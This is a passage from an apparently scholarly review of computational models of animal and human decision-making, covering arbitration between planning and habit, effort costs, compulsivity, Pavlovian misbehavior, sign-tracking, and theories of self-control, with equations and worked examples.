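Calculating a full probability distribution for every action takes a lot of computation. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, proposed that the brain instead tracks how often each controller has recently been wrong, with large recent errors making a controller unreliable. A model-based controller is wrong when an action leads somewhere unexpected, and a model-free controller is wrong when the reward is larger or smaller than expected.

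Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, give the equations. If P is the weight on the model-based controller,

dP/dt = α(1 − P) − γP

The rate α moves control toward the model-based controller, and γ moves it away. (Kim and colleagues write β for the second rate.) Each rate depends on the uncertainty, χ, of the controller that is losing control:

α = A₁ / (1 + e^(B₁(1 − χ_MF)))

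γ = A₂ / (1 + e^(B₂(1 − χ_MB)))

The researchers fit the constants A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ to each person, and MF and MB stand for model-free and model-based. When the model-free controller becomes more uncertain, α rises and control shifts toward planning. If α and γ stay fixed, the weight on planning, P, settles at α / (α + γ), which would be 0.75 for α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1.

The final value of an action is a weighted average of the two estimates, P × Q_MB + (1 − P) × Q_MF. After late devaluation in the example above, the press was worth 0.10 according to tree search and 0.80 according to the cache. The 2005 rule uses 0.80, while averaging with a planning weight P of 0.75 gives about 0.28. An average can explain why the rats of 1981 pressed less after devaluation but did not stop, although Daw and colleagues had noted that their rule could also average the estimates. The reliability rule sets one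 weight for the controllers as a whole, whereas the 2005 rule compares them separately for each action.

Lee and colleagues scanned people's brains during a task that Kim and colleagues later adopted. On each trial, the participant chose left or right twice and ended at a coin worth up to 40 points. In some blocks, a colored box showed which color of coin would count, and that color changed from trial to trial. These blocks encouraged planning because a stored value is little use when the goal keeps changing. In other blocks, the box was white and any coin counted. The experimenters also varied how predictable the moves were, so that a choice led to one of two places with probabilities of either 90 and 10 percent or 50 and 50 percent. Planning helps less when both places are equally likely.

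Activity in two frontal brain areas, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked the reliability of the controllers. When the model gave more weight to planning, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex seemed to suppress part of the putamen, a region of the striatum that Lee and colleagues associate with model-free values. On this interpretation, arbitration works by restraining habit when planning is more reliable.

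*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019) reports the same prefrontal signals in a later experiment. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex most closely tracked the reliability of whichever controller was more reliable at the time. An arbitrator would need to compute this, but the activity also tracked how close people's choices came to the best available, so it might instead reflect confidence or good performance. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) argues that it remains unknown whether any arbitrator regulates the two controllers, and that instructed tasks with separate trials are a poor way to find out because the original evidence came from animals that explored and acted at their own pace.

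### The cost of effort

None of these rules gives a direct role to effort, although Lee and colleagues did build in a general bias toward the model-free controller to allow for it. Kool and colleagues propose that people learn how much each controller usually earns in a given task, subtract a cost for the mental effort of planning, and favor the controller with the better result. They state the rule in words. In symbols, planning is worthwhile if

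k × (G_MB − G_MF) > C

where G_MB and G_MF are what the two controllers earn at ordinary stakes, k multiplies the stakes, and C is the cost of planning. If planning earns an extra 0.1 points per trial and its cost is equivalent to 0.3 points, it isn't worth the effort. If the stakes are five times as high, it is.

The standard task for separating the two kinds of learning in people, which Daw and others introduced in 2011, turned out unsuitable for testing this. Each first choice leads to one of two places 70 percent of the time and to the other 30 percent of the time, where a second choice may bring a reward. If a reward follows one of the rarer moves, a model-free learner repeats its first choice because that choice ended in reward, while a model-based learner switches because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the place where the reward was. People show a mixture of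 both patterns. But planning hardly increases earnings in this task. Among 197 participants, those who planned more did not earn reliably more, and simulations gave the same result.

Kool and colleagues therefore designed a new task with two starting points, from each of which participants could choose to go to either of the same two places, with no chance involved in the route. A model-based learner that finds a good reward from one starting point can use that knowledge at the other, whereas a model-free learner has to learn from each starting point separately. Participants who planned more did earn more in this task (correlation 0.55).

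In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), the experimenters multiplied the rewards by five on some trials and told participants beforehand. They estimated how much each person planned as a weight, w, between 0 (entirely model-free) and 1 (entirely model-based). In the new task, with 98 participants, the median weight was 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes. In the older task, with 100 participants, it was 0.17 and 0.31, but that difference was not statistically reliable. People did notice the stakes in the older task, because they chose the better-valued option more consistently when more money was available. Apparently, they planned more at high stakes only in the task where planning increased their winnings.

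The 2005 uncertainty rule does not explain this. Multiplying every reward by five multiplies both controllers' variances by 25, so the controller with the smaller variance stays the same. Higher stakes also do not make either controller more reliable, as Lee and colleagues define reliability.

Kool and colleagues think the result is also hard to explain with the speed–accuracy rule, but this is less clear. If the cached values grow with the stakes, the value of perfect information also grows fivefold on a high-stakes trial, while the average reward rate barely changes, so the rule would predict more planning. The older task is harder to reconcile with the rule. Because the rule assumes that planning always gives perfect values, it should predict more planning there as well.

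In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) varied how much planning a trial required instead of the benefit of planning. Some trials needed one choice to reach a reward and others needed two. Among 98 participants, the average weight on planning was 0.70 on the shorter trials and 0.50 at the start of the longer ones. Noise that builds up with each step of search would produce the same pattern, so this first experiment does not favor effort over uncertainty as the explanation.

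The second experiment separates them better. Participants had ten seconds for each choice instead of two, and they practiced the routes until they could reach a named planet 15 times in a row. On occasional test trials, one planet held a very large prize. The 54 participants who took the right first step on every test trial could evidently plan the longer routes, but they too planned less on ordinary longer trials. People therefore seem to sometimes choose not to plan when they can. One could defend the 2005 rule by arguing that the prize made people search more carefully and so with less noise, but this would already mean that the benefits of accuracy affect how much people plan.

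A third experiment fits the cost–benefit rule less well. In it, planning no longer earned more on either kind of trial. People who planned only to earn more should have stopped, but participants' average weight on planning was still 0.55. People may need much longer than one session to learn that planning has no advantage, or they may plan partly by default.

There is also a problem of regress, because an animal that calculates whether a calculation is worthwhile has already spent some of the effort it is trying to save. Keramati and colleagues answer that their VPI has a simple formula, which is quick to evaluate compared with searching a tree. Kool and colleagues prefer to avoid the calculation by having the brain learn the worth of each controller from past results, much as it learns the cached value of an action, which would make the decision to plan something like a habit.

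### When the rules of the task change

*Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* (2022) again found more planning at high stakes. It also found that people planned less in blocks where the routes changed than in blocks where they stayed the same. Daw and colleagues had predicted that unexpected changes would increase planning, because tree search makes better use of scarce experience. But a changed route makes the map wrong as well as the cached values. The reliability rule explains this result more easily, because each surprise about where an action leads lowers the estimated reliability of the model-based controller. So does the cost–benefit rule, if relearning the map takes effort.

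The 2005 prediction might still hold if the rewards change but the routes do not, since the map would stay useful while the cached values went out of date. Devaluation in rats is a change of this kind, but it happens once and without warning, so beforehand the animal has no reason to prefer planning.

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) treats uncertainty and limited mental resources as parts of a single calculation of benefits and drawbacks. This seems the most reasonable way to combine the findings, because a controller's uncertainty affects how much planning is likely to improve a decision, while effort and time affect whether that improvement is worthwhile. But a rule with so many terms can fit almost any result unless researchers measure the terms separately.

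### Compulsive behavior

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat actions they often recognize as pointless, and one theory attributes this to an imbalance between habitual and goal-directed control. Kim and colleagues used the reliability rule to examine how such an imbalance might arise. Thirty patients and 30 healthy people did the colored-box task in a scanner.

The patients relied less on planning than healthy people did, most clearly when the box specified a color and the moves were predictable, the conditions that most favor planning. They also earned less in those blocks. When conditions favored model-free choice, the groups did not differ reliably in strategy or earnings. In the fitted model, the patients' model-based predictions were more uncertain than those of healthy people, but their model-free predictions were about equally uncertain. The patients' apparent excess of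 habit may therefore result from unreliable planning rather than unusually strong habits.

In the patients, activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, part of the proposed arbitrator, tracked the reliability of planning less closely. The apparent suppression of the putamen was also weaker, and patients with weaker suppression tended to have more severe compulsions (r = −0.57). These findings do not show that faulty arbitration causes compulsions, because they are correlations in a fairly small group and 27 of the 30 patients were taking antidepressants.

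The study is also a limited test of the reliability rule. Kim and colleagues' model fitted people's choices better than a purely model-based or purely model-free learner did, but they did not compare it with the other arbitration rules. A patient who found planning unusually tiring would also plan less, and might learn a poorer map as a result. Offering more money could help separate these explanations, because it can make up for extra effort but does not improve a poor map.

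*Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* (2025) reports a similar test in people who drank alcohol and people who did not. Higher stakes increased planning in the non-drinkers but had no reliable effect in the drinkers. However, the two groups earned about the same and did not differ reliably in how much they planned at either low or high stakes. If the drinkers had a difficulty, it was in increasing their planning when the stakes rose.

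## A Pavlovian controller enters the model, 2006–2014

None of these arbitration rules can explain why a pigeon keeps pecking when pecking cancels its food. If the bird has never earned food by pecking, both controllers should value a peck at about zero, so the bird should not peck, whichever controller makes the choice.

Ordinary reinforcement learning models treat Pavlovian learning as learning to predict and instrumental learning as learning to act, so only instrumental learning produces actions. But Dayan and colleagues point out that an experimenter can tell that an animal has learned a prediction only because the animal responds to it, and the models leave that response out. They also treat actions as interchangeable labels. If the experimenter swapped the rewards for pecking and holding back, a simulated bird would learn the new arrangement as easily as the old one. The theory doesn't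 explain why a bird that expects food pecks rather than flaps its wings, or why it keeps pecking even when pecking loses it food.

### Adding an urge to peck

Dayan and colleagues added the missing response to a very simple learner. On each trial the simulated pigeon either withholds its peck and gets a reward of 1, or pecks and gets 0. It learns three quantities, which all start at zero:

- v, the average reward per trial, which it updates on every trial
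- qN, the value of withholding ("no-go"), which it updates only after withholding
- qG, the value of pecking ("go"), which it updates only after pecking

Each quantity changes by a fraction η of its prediction error. With practice, qN approaches 1, while qG stays at 0. The average v approaches p, the share of trials on which the bird withholds, because it gets food only on those trials.

The bird's instrumental preference depends on each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the average. The advantages are qN − v for withholding and qG − v for pecking. The v cancels in the comparison, so without any Pavlovian influence

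p(withhold) = σ(µ(qN − qG)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns a preference into a probability, so a preference of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. µ sets how strongly the bird favors the better action, as β does in the 2005 model. At µ = 5, a fully trained bird withholds on 99 percent of trials.

The Pavlovian controller enters as a bonus for pecking. Dayan and colleagues label pecking as the inborn response and add v to its advantage. The Pavlovian weight ω, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much this bonus counts against the instrumental advantages:

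withhold: (1 − ω)(qN − v)

peck: (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

The choice rule then becomes

p(withhold) = σ(µ((1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv))

The last term, ωv, is the urge to peck. It depends on how much food the bird expects when the key lights up, not on the past results of pecking.

A bird with ω = 0.8, µ = 5 and a learning rate of 0.1 starts with an even chance of pecking. If it withholds on the first trial and gets grain, qN and v both rise to 0.1. The instrumental part now favors withholding by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, but the Pavlovian part favors pecking by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance of withholding on the next trial therefore drops from 50 to 43 percent, even though withholding was rewarded. In a bird with ω = 0.2, the same experience raises the chance of withholding to 57 percent.

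Once learning is complete, qN is 1, qG is 0 and v equals p, so p has to satisfy

p = σ(µ(1 − ω − ωp))

Solving this for µ = 5 gives:

| Pavlovian weight ω | Trials on which the bird withholds and eats | Trials on which it pecks and loses the food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 24% | 76% |

At ω = 2/3, the instrumental preference (1/3) and the urge to peck (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) cancel, so the bird pecks on half of the trials whatever the value of µ.

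The probability p appears on both sides of the equation because the bird's success feeds back on its behavior. The more often the bird withholds pecking, the better the key predicts food and the stronger the urge to peck, but more pecking makes the key a worse predictor and weakens the urge. Even at ω = 1, where the instrumental controller has no influence, the bird does not peck every time, because a bird that always pecked would soon stop expecting food. Staddon and Simmelhag had predicted such a balance but did not quantify it. The feedback could also explain, without the hidden reward that Schwartz considered, why some of the Williams and Williams pigeons pecked on and off, although Dayan and colleagues did not simulate such swings.

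The rule can also be applied to the pigeons that pecked less at a red key, where a peck cancelled the grain, than at a white key, where it did not. At the white key, pecking and not pecking yield the same reward, so qN − qG is zero and only the urge to peck remains. With µ = 5 and ω = 2/3, a bird that gets food on half of the trials with each color would peck red on 50 percent of trials and white on 84 percent. The birds' sensitivity to consequences is therefore compatible with a Pavlovian controller that ignores them, as long as an instrumental controller also influences the choice.

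A bird's rate of pecking is not enough to determine its Pavlovian weight, because the estimate depends on µ, which is also unknown. If µ is 5, Schwartz's four pigeons, which pecked on 47 to 66 percent of trials, would have weights between about 0.64 and 0.85, and the Williams and Williams bird that kept over 90 percent of its grain would have a weight below 0.3. If µ is 10, that last bird's weight could be as high as 0.41.

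The same bonus helps the bird when pecking earns the food. Dayan and colleagues note that autoshaping gets pigeons to peck reliably sooner than rewarding them only when they peck.

### A light that draws an animal off its route

An omission schedule involves only one choice per trial. To show how a Pavlovian response could distort a whole series of choices, Dayan and colleagues simulated an animal in a maze of 8 by 12 squares. The animal moves one square at a time and stays put if it hits a wall or fence. Food lies just inside a fence shaped like an "n". A square T steps from the food is worth 0.9^T, which is 0.59 at five steps and 0.35 at ten, so the animal usually finds a near-shortest path.

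Then a light comes on elsewhere in the maze. The animal has learned that this light comes before food, so its Pavlovian controller favors approaching it. If ω is small, the animal still heads for the food, but if ω is large, it turns toward the light from almost anywhere. At intermediate values, the outcome depends on where the animal starts. The region from which it will probably reach the light before the food is called the light's "event horizon" in the paper.

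Both controllers assign value to the light, since animals will also learn to press a lever just to turn on a light that used to come before food. But the instrumental controller produces whatever action turns the light on, while the Pavlovian controller can only produce approach once it is lit.

For convenience, Dayan and colleagues gave the Pavlovian controller the best route to the light, including any detour around the fence. Real animals may approach more crudely. The paper cites a 1925 book by Wolfgang Köhler, which described dogs with food on the far side of a boomerang-shaped fence. Dogs that started far enough from the food ran around the fence and ate the food, but those that started close to the fence ran straight toward the food and never reached it. Chimpanzees apparently did not make this mistake. Since the more distant dogs managed the detour, being close to the food seems to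 be why the others failed. In a more realistic model, the Pavlovian controller would pull the animal in a straight line, and pull harder at short range.

### Why misbehavior might grow with practice

The Brelands' pigs carried coins well for weeks before they began to root them, a delay that a Pavlovian urge alone does not explain. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the misbehavior depends on habit. In their account, the goal-directed controller predicts the consequences of each action early in training, including that rooting delays the food, so it can easily rule rooting out. Later the habitual controller takes over. It does not consider consequences, so the Pavlovian urge can compete directly with its cached values.

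This account fits the pigs well but the pigeons less well. Pigeons' pecking under an omission rule usually holds steady or declines with training, but on this account it should increase as habit takes over. Pigeons may plan too little to perform well early in training, but nobody has shown this.

The paper proposes a test using brain lesions. Damage to the infralimbic cortex or the dorsolateral striatum keeps rats' lever pressing goal-directed, so it should also prevent or delay misbehavior. Damage to the prelimbic cortex or the dorsomedial striatum makes lever pressing habitual, so it should make misbehavior appear early. The ball-bearing task of Boakes and colleagues would suit this experiment, but nobody appears to have published one.

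Related experiments have had mixed results. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex activation disrupts Pavlovian incentive motivation* describes an experiment in which researchers inhibited prelimbic neurons that connect to part of the thalamus. Rats that normally went to the food tray during a signal began to approach the signal instead, and stimulating the neurons had the opposite effect. This is roughly what the proposal predicts, because weakening an area that supports goal-directed control brought out the more Pavlovian-looking response. However, *Dorsomedial striatum lesions affect adjustment to reward uncertainty* reports the reverse of what the proposal would suggest. When food followed a signal lever only some of the time, rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum pressed the lever less and visited the food cup more.

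The habit circuit does not seem necessary for approach itself. In *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine D1-Receptor-Expressing Neurons Control the Acquisition of Sign-Tracking*, mice learned to approach a signal for food normally when the experimenters inhibited neurons in either the dorsomedial or the dorsolateral striatum. *Long-lasting contribution of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core* (2017) found that approach depended on dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum, but not in the dorsolateral striatum, no matter how long the rats had trained. However, approaching the signal carried no penalty in these experiments, whereas the proposal concerns what happens when an inborn response interferes with a trained one.

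*The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex* did test a response that lost rats food, but it was a trained response. Rats first learned to press a lever for food, and then pressing began to prevent food. Rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, the region that includes the prelimbic area, reduced their pressing as controls did. When pressing instead had no effect on whether food came, the damaged rats kept pressing and the controls did not. So a rat can learn without this region to withhold a press that prevents food. The proposed test would show whether it can also withhold an inborn response.

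### What the model takes for granted

Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they had to fill in many details with few data. The most important is ω. They expected it to be fairly high, because evolution has had a long time to select useful inborn responses. They thought experience might lower it if those responses kept failing, through a process they compare to the will. But the model contains no rule for setting ω, and nobody had measured it. There was also no evidence that the urge to peck equals v, or that it simply adds to the instrumental advantage.

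The maze simulation also had to assume that the light and the food have the same nominal value and that the animal has finished learning about both. Animals may also navigate by special mechanisms that have little to do with pressing levers. It was also unclear whether hunger changes Pavlovian values immediately or only after new learning, and so whether a well-fed animal would still go to the light.

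The model also does not explain why pigeons peck, because the modelers assumed in advance that pecking was the Pavlovian response. The equations derive only what follows from that assumption. An account such as Timberlake's feeding systems has to specify the response. Specifying it is harder for threats, which can make an animal withdraw, freeze or attack. The paper mentions squirrel monkeys that bit their restraining leash more when experimenters punished them for biting it.

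Finally, the simulated bird can only peck or not peck, so the model cannot show a response changing form. Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023) describe such a change in rats in *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors*. Their rats learned over 12 days that a lever came before a food pellet, and they grabbed and bit it. For the next seven days, moving the lever cancelled the pellet. The rats soon moved it less, but videos showed that they still went to the lever and sniffed or watched it, which did not cancel the pellet. Counting only lever presses would suggest that the Pavlovian response had faded, when much of it had only become gentler. Drugs that blocked one type of receptor for the neurotransmitter acetylcholine in the nucleus accumbens made the rats keep up their original behavior for longer, and blocking another type made them adjust sooner.

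### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

If the Pavlovian weight varies between animals, the same procedure should produce very different behavior. Rats do differ in this way, even when their behavior has no effect on the food. Some rats, called sign-trackers, mostly go to the signal, while others, called goal-trackers, mostly go to the place where the food will arrive. Goal-tracking is not necessarily goal-directed, because the term describes only where the rat goes.

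Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, studied two lines of rats bred over 20 generations for high or low activity in a new place. When a lever appeared for eight seconds before each delivery of food, the more active line became sign-trackers and the less active line became goal-trackers. Both learned at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both, but it became more attractive to the sign-trackers. Both lines would poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, even without food, and the sign-trackers did so more.

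The researchers then measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six days of training. Many neuroscientists hold that brief bursts of dopamine signal prediction errors. On that theory, food should cause a burst at first, but as the rat learns to expect the food, the burst should come when the lever appears instead. This happened in the sign-trackers. In the goal-trackers, the response to food did not shrink, although they had learned just as well that food was coming. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers that had not been specially bred showed the same two patterns, so the difference is unlikely to be a by-product of breeding.

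Flagel and colleagues gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, before each of seven training sessions. Neither line responded normally under the drug. In an eighth session without it, the less active line went to the food tray as much as rats that had never received the drug, so it must have learned while on the drug. The other line did not approach the lever. This result also suggested that dopamine was necessary for learning to sign-track but not for learning to goal-track.

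Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a clicking sound to produce goal-tracking, and tested two types of dopamine receptor separately. Learning to sign-track required both types, while learning to goal-track required only one, the D1 receptor. Goal-tracking therefore depends on dopamine, though less than sign-tracking does. Conversely, *Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking* found that inhibiting a pathway from the hypothalamus to the thalamus reduced goal-tracking and left sign-tracking unchanged. Together the results suggest that the two responses depend on partly different circuits.

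Researchers still dispute what the dopamine does. The 2026 review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* finds that the evidence fits the theory of incentive salience better than the theory that dopamine only signals prediction errors. In the theory of incentive salience, dopamine makes a cue attractive in its own right.

### A value for each object

Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, found a way to keep the prediction errors. They changed what the errors are about. Most model-free learners store a value for a whole situation, such as "lever out, rat beside the tray". Theirs stores a value V(f) for each object f, such as the lever or the tray, and updates only the object to which the animal is attending:

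V(f) ← V(f) + η(r + γV(f′) − V(f))

Here f′ is the most valuable object in the next situation, and γ is a discount for delay. A model-based system works alongside this one and calculates each action's advantage from a map of the task. The model adds the two together, with a weight that plays much the same part as ω in the 2006 model:

value of an action = (1 − ω) × advantage + ω × value of the object it is directed at

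Both systems learn from the same food but favor different actions. The model-based system favors goal-tracking because, on the map, waiting at the tray is the quickest way to eat. The object values favor the lever. The tray is always there, and the rat often finds it empty between trials, which lowers the tray's value. The lever appears only when food is on its way, so its value stays high.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going to the tray has an advantage of 0 and going to the lever −0.1, while the tray as an object is worth 0.5 and the lever 0.9. At ω = 0.1 the tray scores 0.05 and the lever 0, so the rat will tend to go to the tray. At ω = 0.5 the tray scores 0.25 and the lever 0.40, so it will tend to go to the lever. The two actions score equally at ω = 0.2. Two rats that have learned the same things can therefore behave differently if their values of ω differ.

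The dopamine results follow if dopamine signals the errors in the object values. A sign-tracker attends to the lever, which reliably comes before food, so the error moves from the food to the lever as usual. A goal-tracker attends to the tray, which loses value between trials, so food there is always a little better than expected and the error at the time of food never disappears. Blocking dopamine stops the object values from changing, so sign-tracking cannot develop, but the map does not depend on these errors.

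Lesaint and colleagues fit the model's parameters to how often rats approached the lever and the tray. Without refitting, the model also reproduced the main patterns in the dopamine recordings and the drug experiment. They also tried an extended version of the 2006 model, which gave a bonus for going to the lever. It could also produce sign-trackers, goal-trackers and rats in between, but not the two patterns of dopamine or the effect of the drug.

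The model also predicted that longer gaps between trials would produce more sign-tracking and a larger dopamine response to food, because they give a rat more time to find the food cup empty. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*, with average gaps of 60 seconds for seven rats and 120 seconds for twelve. The rats with longer gaps spent more time in the food cup between trials (15.1 seconds against 6.8) and did more sign-tracking. Their dopamine rose when food came, but in the other group it did not rise reliably above its usual level.

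The behavioral half of this prediction was fairly safe, because earlier experiments had found less sign-tracking with short gaps. The dopamine half was riskier and gives the model real support. But the longer gaps also increased the response to the lever, which the model had not predicted. The rats with shorter gaps often visited the food cup first and then turned to the lever within the same eight seconds, so a rat can act as both types in a single trial.

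### Two kinds of pigeon

Later in 2014, Lesaint and colleagues applied almost the same model to pigeons under an omission rule, to explain why most of the birds in Williams and Williams's study kept pecking while those in Sanabria and colleagues' study nearly stopped. With the weight on object values at 0.9, simulated pigeons kept pecking and lost almost half their food. At 0.2, they pecked a few times while exploring and then held back. On this account, the birds in Williams and Williams's study were mostly sign-trackers and those in Sanabria and colleagues' study were mostly goal-trackers.

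Separate values for separate objects also explain why a harmless second key drew the pecks away. Food always follows the harmless key, but it follows the other key only when the bird does not peck that key, so the harmless key gains more value. When the keys switch roles, their values gradually switch too. The 2006 model has difficulty explaining this because it has one bonus for one Pavlovian action, and its equations do not specify how to divide that bonus between two keys.

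The pigeon simulations are weaker evidence than the rat simulations. Lesaint and colleagues set the parameters by hand, because the published pigeon data were not detailed enough for an automatic fit, and aimed only to reproduce the general pattern. They used the same simplified task for both experiments, although the procedures differed, and so assumed that nearly all of the difference in results came from the birds. They acknowledge that the procedures may also have mattered.

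An explanation based on individual differences would also require the two laboratories' flocks to differ. If half of all pigeons were goal-trackers, the chance that twelve birds would all be goal-trackers would be one in 4,096. Such a difference between flocks is possible, since rats from different suppliers differ in how many of them sign-track. Nearly all the pigeons in Brown and Jenkins's autoshaping experiment pecked the key, which also casts doubt on the idea that many pigeons prefer the feeder, although a single peck was enough for a bird to count.

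An experimenter could settle this by giving each pigeon ordinary autoshaping, recording whether it goes to the key or the feeder, and then introducing the omission rule. If Lesaint and colleagues are right, the early records should predict which birds will keep losing food. As another test, they suggest closing off the feeder between trials. A bird that cannot find the feeder empty should value it more and peck the key less.

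Even a good result would not show that the simulated systems correspond to separate Pavlovian and instrumental controllers. In the rat paper both systems produce Pavlovian behavior, while in the pigeon paper the model-based system represents instrumental control. Lesaint and colleagues write that no result from the omission experiments requires a model-based system, and that an ordinary model-free one would have done about as well. Neither they nor Dayan and colleagues simulated all three controllers together. The 2006 simulations combine a Pavlovian controller with a habitual one, and the pigeon simulations combine a Pavlovian controller with a goal-directed one, so the idea that misbehavior grows as habit replaces planning remained a verbal argument.

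## Why three controllers explain more than two routes, 2004–2014

Most theories of self-control have two parts, one that favors the immediate reward and one that can hold back. Dayan and colleagues presented their 2006 model partly as a reply to an economic theory of this kind. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls developed another, in which the two parts are separate routes to action. The economic theory and Rolls's theory both explain familiar human experiences that the work on pigeons and pigs does not address.

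### Rewards and reasons

In *Consciousness, Decision-Making and Neural Computation*, Rolls distinguishes an implicit, unconscious route for well-learned actions from an explicit, conscious route that involves reasoning. Genes shape the implicit route by determining what is rewarding, such as the taste of food to a hungry animal or a pleasant touch. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) estimates that there are around a hundred unlearned rewards and punishers.

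Rolls (2014), in *Precis of Emotion and Decision-Making Explained*, argues that it is more useful for genes to fix an animal's goals than its responses to particular stimuli, because the animal can then learn almost any action that reaches a goal. This explains how a rat can learn to press a lever, which no wild rat ever encountered, for food that nearly all rats like.

The explicit route can plan several steps ahead and turn down a reward that the genes favor. *Emotion and decision-making explained* (Rolls, 2015) gives the example of a person who finds ice cream delicious but decides against it for their health. Reasoning also lets people work out which step of a failed plan was at fault.

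### Feeling and willpower

The economic theory starts instead from the observation in Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996) that people often act against their own interests, know they are doing so and feel unable to stop. Economists had usually assumed that people make mistakes only when they are badly informed. Loewenstein, Rick and Cohen (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, point out that people with phobias typically know that the thing they fear is harmless but are too afraid to act on this knowledge.

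In 2004 Loewenstein and O'Donoghue proposed a model in which an affective (emotional) system is normally in control. A deliberative system can change the affective system's preferences only through willpower, which takes mental effort that the person weighs against the benefit. As Dayan and colleagues describe the model, the deliberative system has both long-term and short-term goals, whereas the affective system has only short-term ones and responds more strongly when a reward is close.

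The model can explain why people make good resolutions and then break them. If each day of delay took the same proportion off a reward's value, a person who preferred one future reward to another would still prefer it when the time came. People's choices often fit a hyperbola better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the reward's value without delay, D is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cake is worth 4, the benefit of refusing it is worth 10 but arrives two days later, and k is 1 per day. Ten days ahead, the cake is worth 4/11, or 0.36, and refusing it is worth 10/13, or 0.77. When the cake is on the table, it is worth 4 and refusing it is worth 10/3, or 3.3. In the 2004 model, this reversal appears if people ignore how much willpower they will need later.

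### Shared goals and few responses

Dayan and colleagues doubted that such conflicts must be between short-term and long-term goals, since habit and planning seem to pursue the same rewards. Drummond and Niv likewise argued that both ways of deciding serve a person's interests and neither is irrational, so they rejected the image of a devil and an angel on the person's shoulders.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described lying in bed, remembering that he had not brushed his teeth, and judging that it would be better that night to stay in bed and sleep. He got up and brushed them anyway. If short-term feeling had overridden long-term reason, he would have stayed in bed. Julia Haas, writing in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, explains the case as habit overriding deliberation. Brushing has nearly always been worthwhile, so the habitual controller has a good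 record and controls his behavior, even though deliberation gives the better answer that night.

Dayan and colleagues compare the affective system of the 2004 model to their Pavlovian controller. But the Pavlovian controller has the same goals as the instrumental one and differs only in that its responses are limited to approach and withdrawal. Approach takes an animal toward whatever reward or sign of reward is within reach, so it can look like a preference for immediate pleasure. On this view, a person's apparent conflict between immediate and later rewards may be a conflict between a fixed response and a flexible one.

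This also contradicts Rolls's account of what genes specify. For a Pavlovian response, they specify the behavior as well as the goal. Dayan and Berridge (2014) write in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that this saves the animal from searching a huge number of possible actions, because evolution has already found one that usually works. The disadvantage is that the animal makes the same response in the unusual cases where it fails.

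Dayan and colleagues did not try to explain all hyperbolic discounting this way. People also discount hyperbolically in purely cognitive tasks, where they have nothing in front of them to approach. The Pavlovian controller has no obvious role in those choices, and a theory of conflicting goals may explain them better.

### A bakery on the way to work

Dayan and colleagues imagine a person on the way to work who passes a bakery that sells cream buns. In the 2004 model, the nearby bun strengthens the affective system's preference for eating now, and the person walks on only if doing so is worth the willpower. In Rolls's terms, genes have made sweet, fatty food rewarding, so the implicit route favors going in, but the person may decide against it by reasoning.

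With three controllers, the same detour can have several causes. The person may have planned it because they think a bun is worth being five minutes late. Someone who stops at the shop every morning may go in out of habit. Or the sight of the bun may trigger approach, which could lead the person into the shop or merely make them choose a street closer to it.

The theories differ most clearly over whether it matters what a person has to do to get a reward. Suppose a bun sits on a tray at arm's length. On some days the shop gives it to anyone who reaches for it, and on others to anyone who pushes the tray away. The bun is equally close, tasty and immediate on both kinds of day, so in the 2004 model it should be equally tempting. The same follows from Rolls's claim that almost any action can serve a goal. But a Pavlovian urge favors reaching, so a dieter should give in more often on days when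 reaching works. Even when feeling and reason agree on eating the bun, a person should be a little slow to push the tray away.

If the person has just eaten three buns and wants no more, the affective system of the 2004 model should no longer motivate going in, and deliberation provides no reason to override that. A strong habit could still take the person through the door. Rolls would agree, because the implicit route in his theory includes habits.

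Tiredness is a less decisive test. In the 2004 model, anything that makes willpower harder to exert should make commuters buy more buns. If tiredness instead shifts control from planning to habit, the result depends on the habit, and a commuter who has walked past the shop for years might do so again. But Dayan and colleagues suspected that Pavlovian urges compete more easily with habit than with planning, which would make the commuter more likely to buy a bun when tired. A three-controller theory can accommodate either result unless someone measures the controllers' strengths beforehand.

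People can give in to temptation without looking impulsive. The philosopher J. L. Austin wrote of taking more than a fair share of an ice-cream dessert "with calm and even with finesse". Haas suggests that the dessert's appeal pruned the option of leaving it on the plate from Austin's planning, so he only had to work out how to take it. This is more speculative than the explanation of the toothbrushing, because Dayan and Berridge describe such pruning as an effect of expected punishment, and a treat may not have the same effect.

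### The will as suppression

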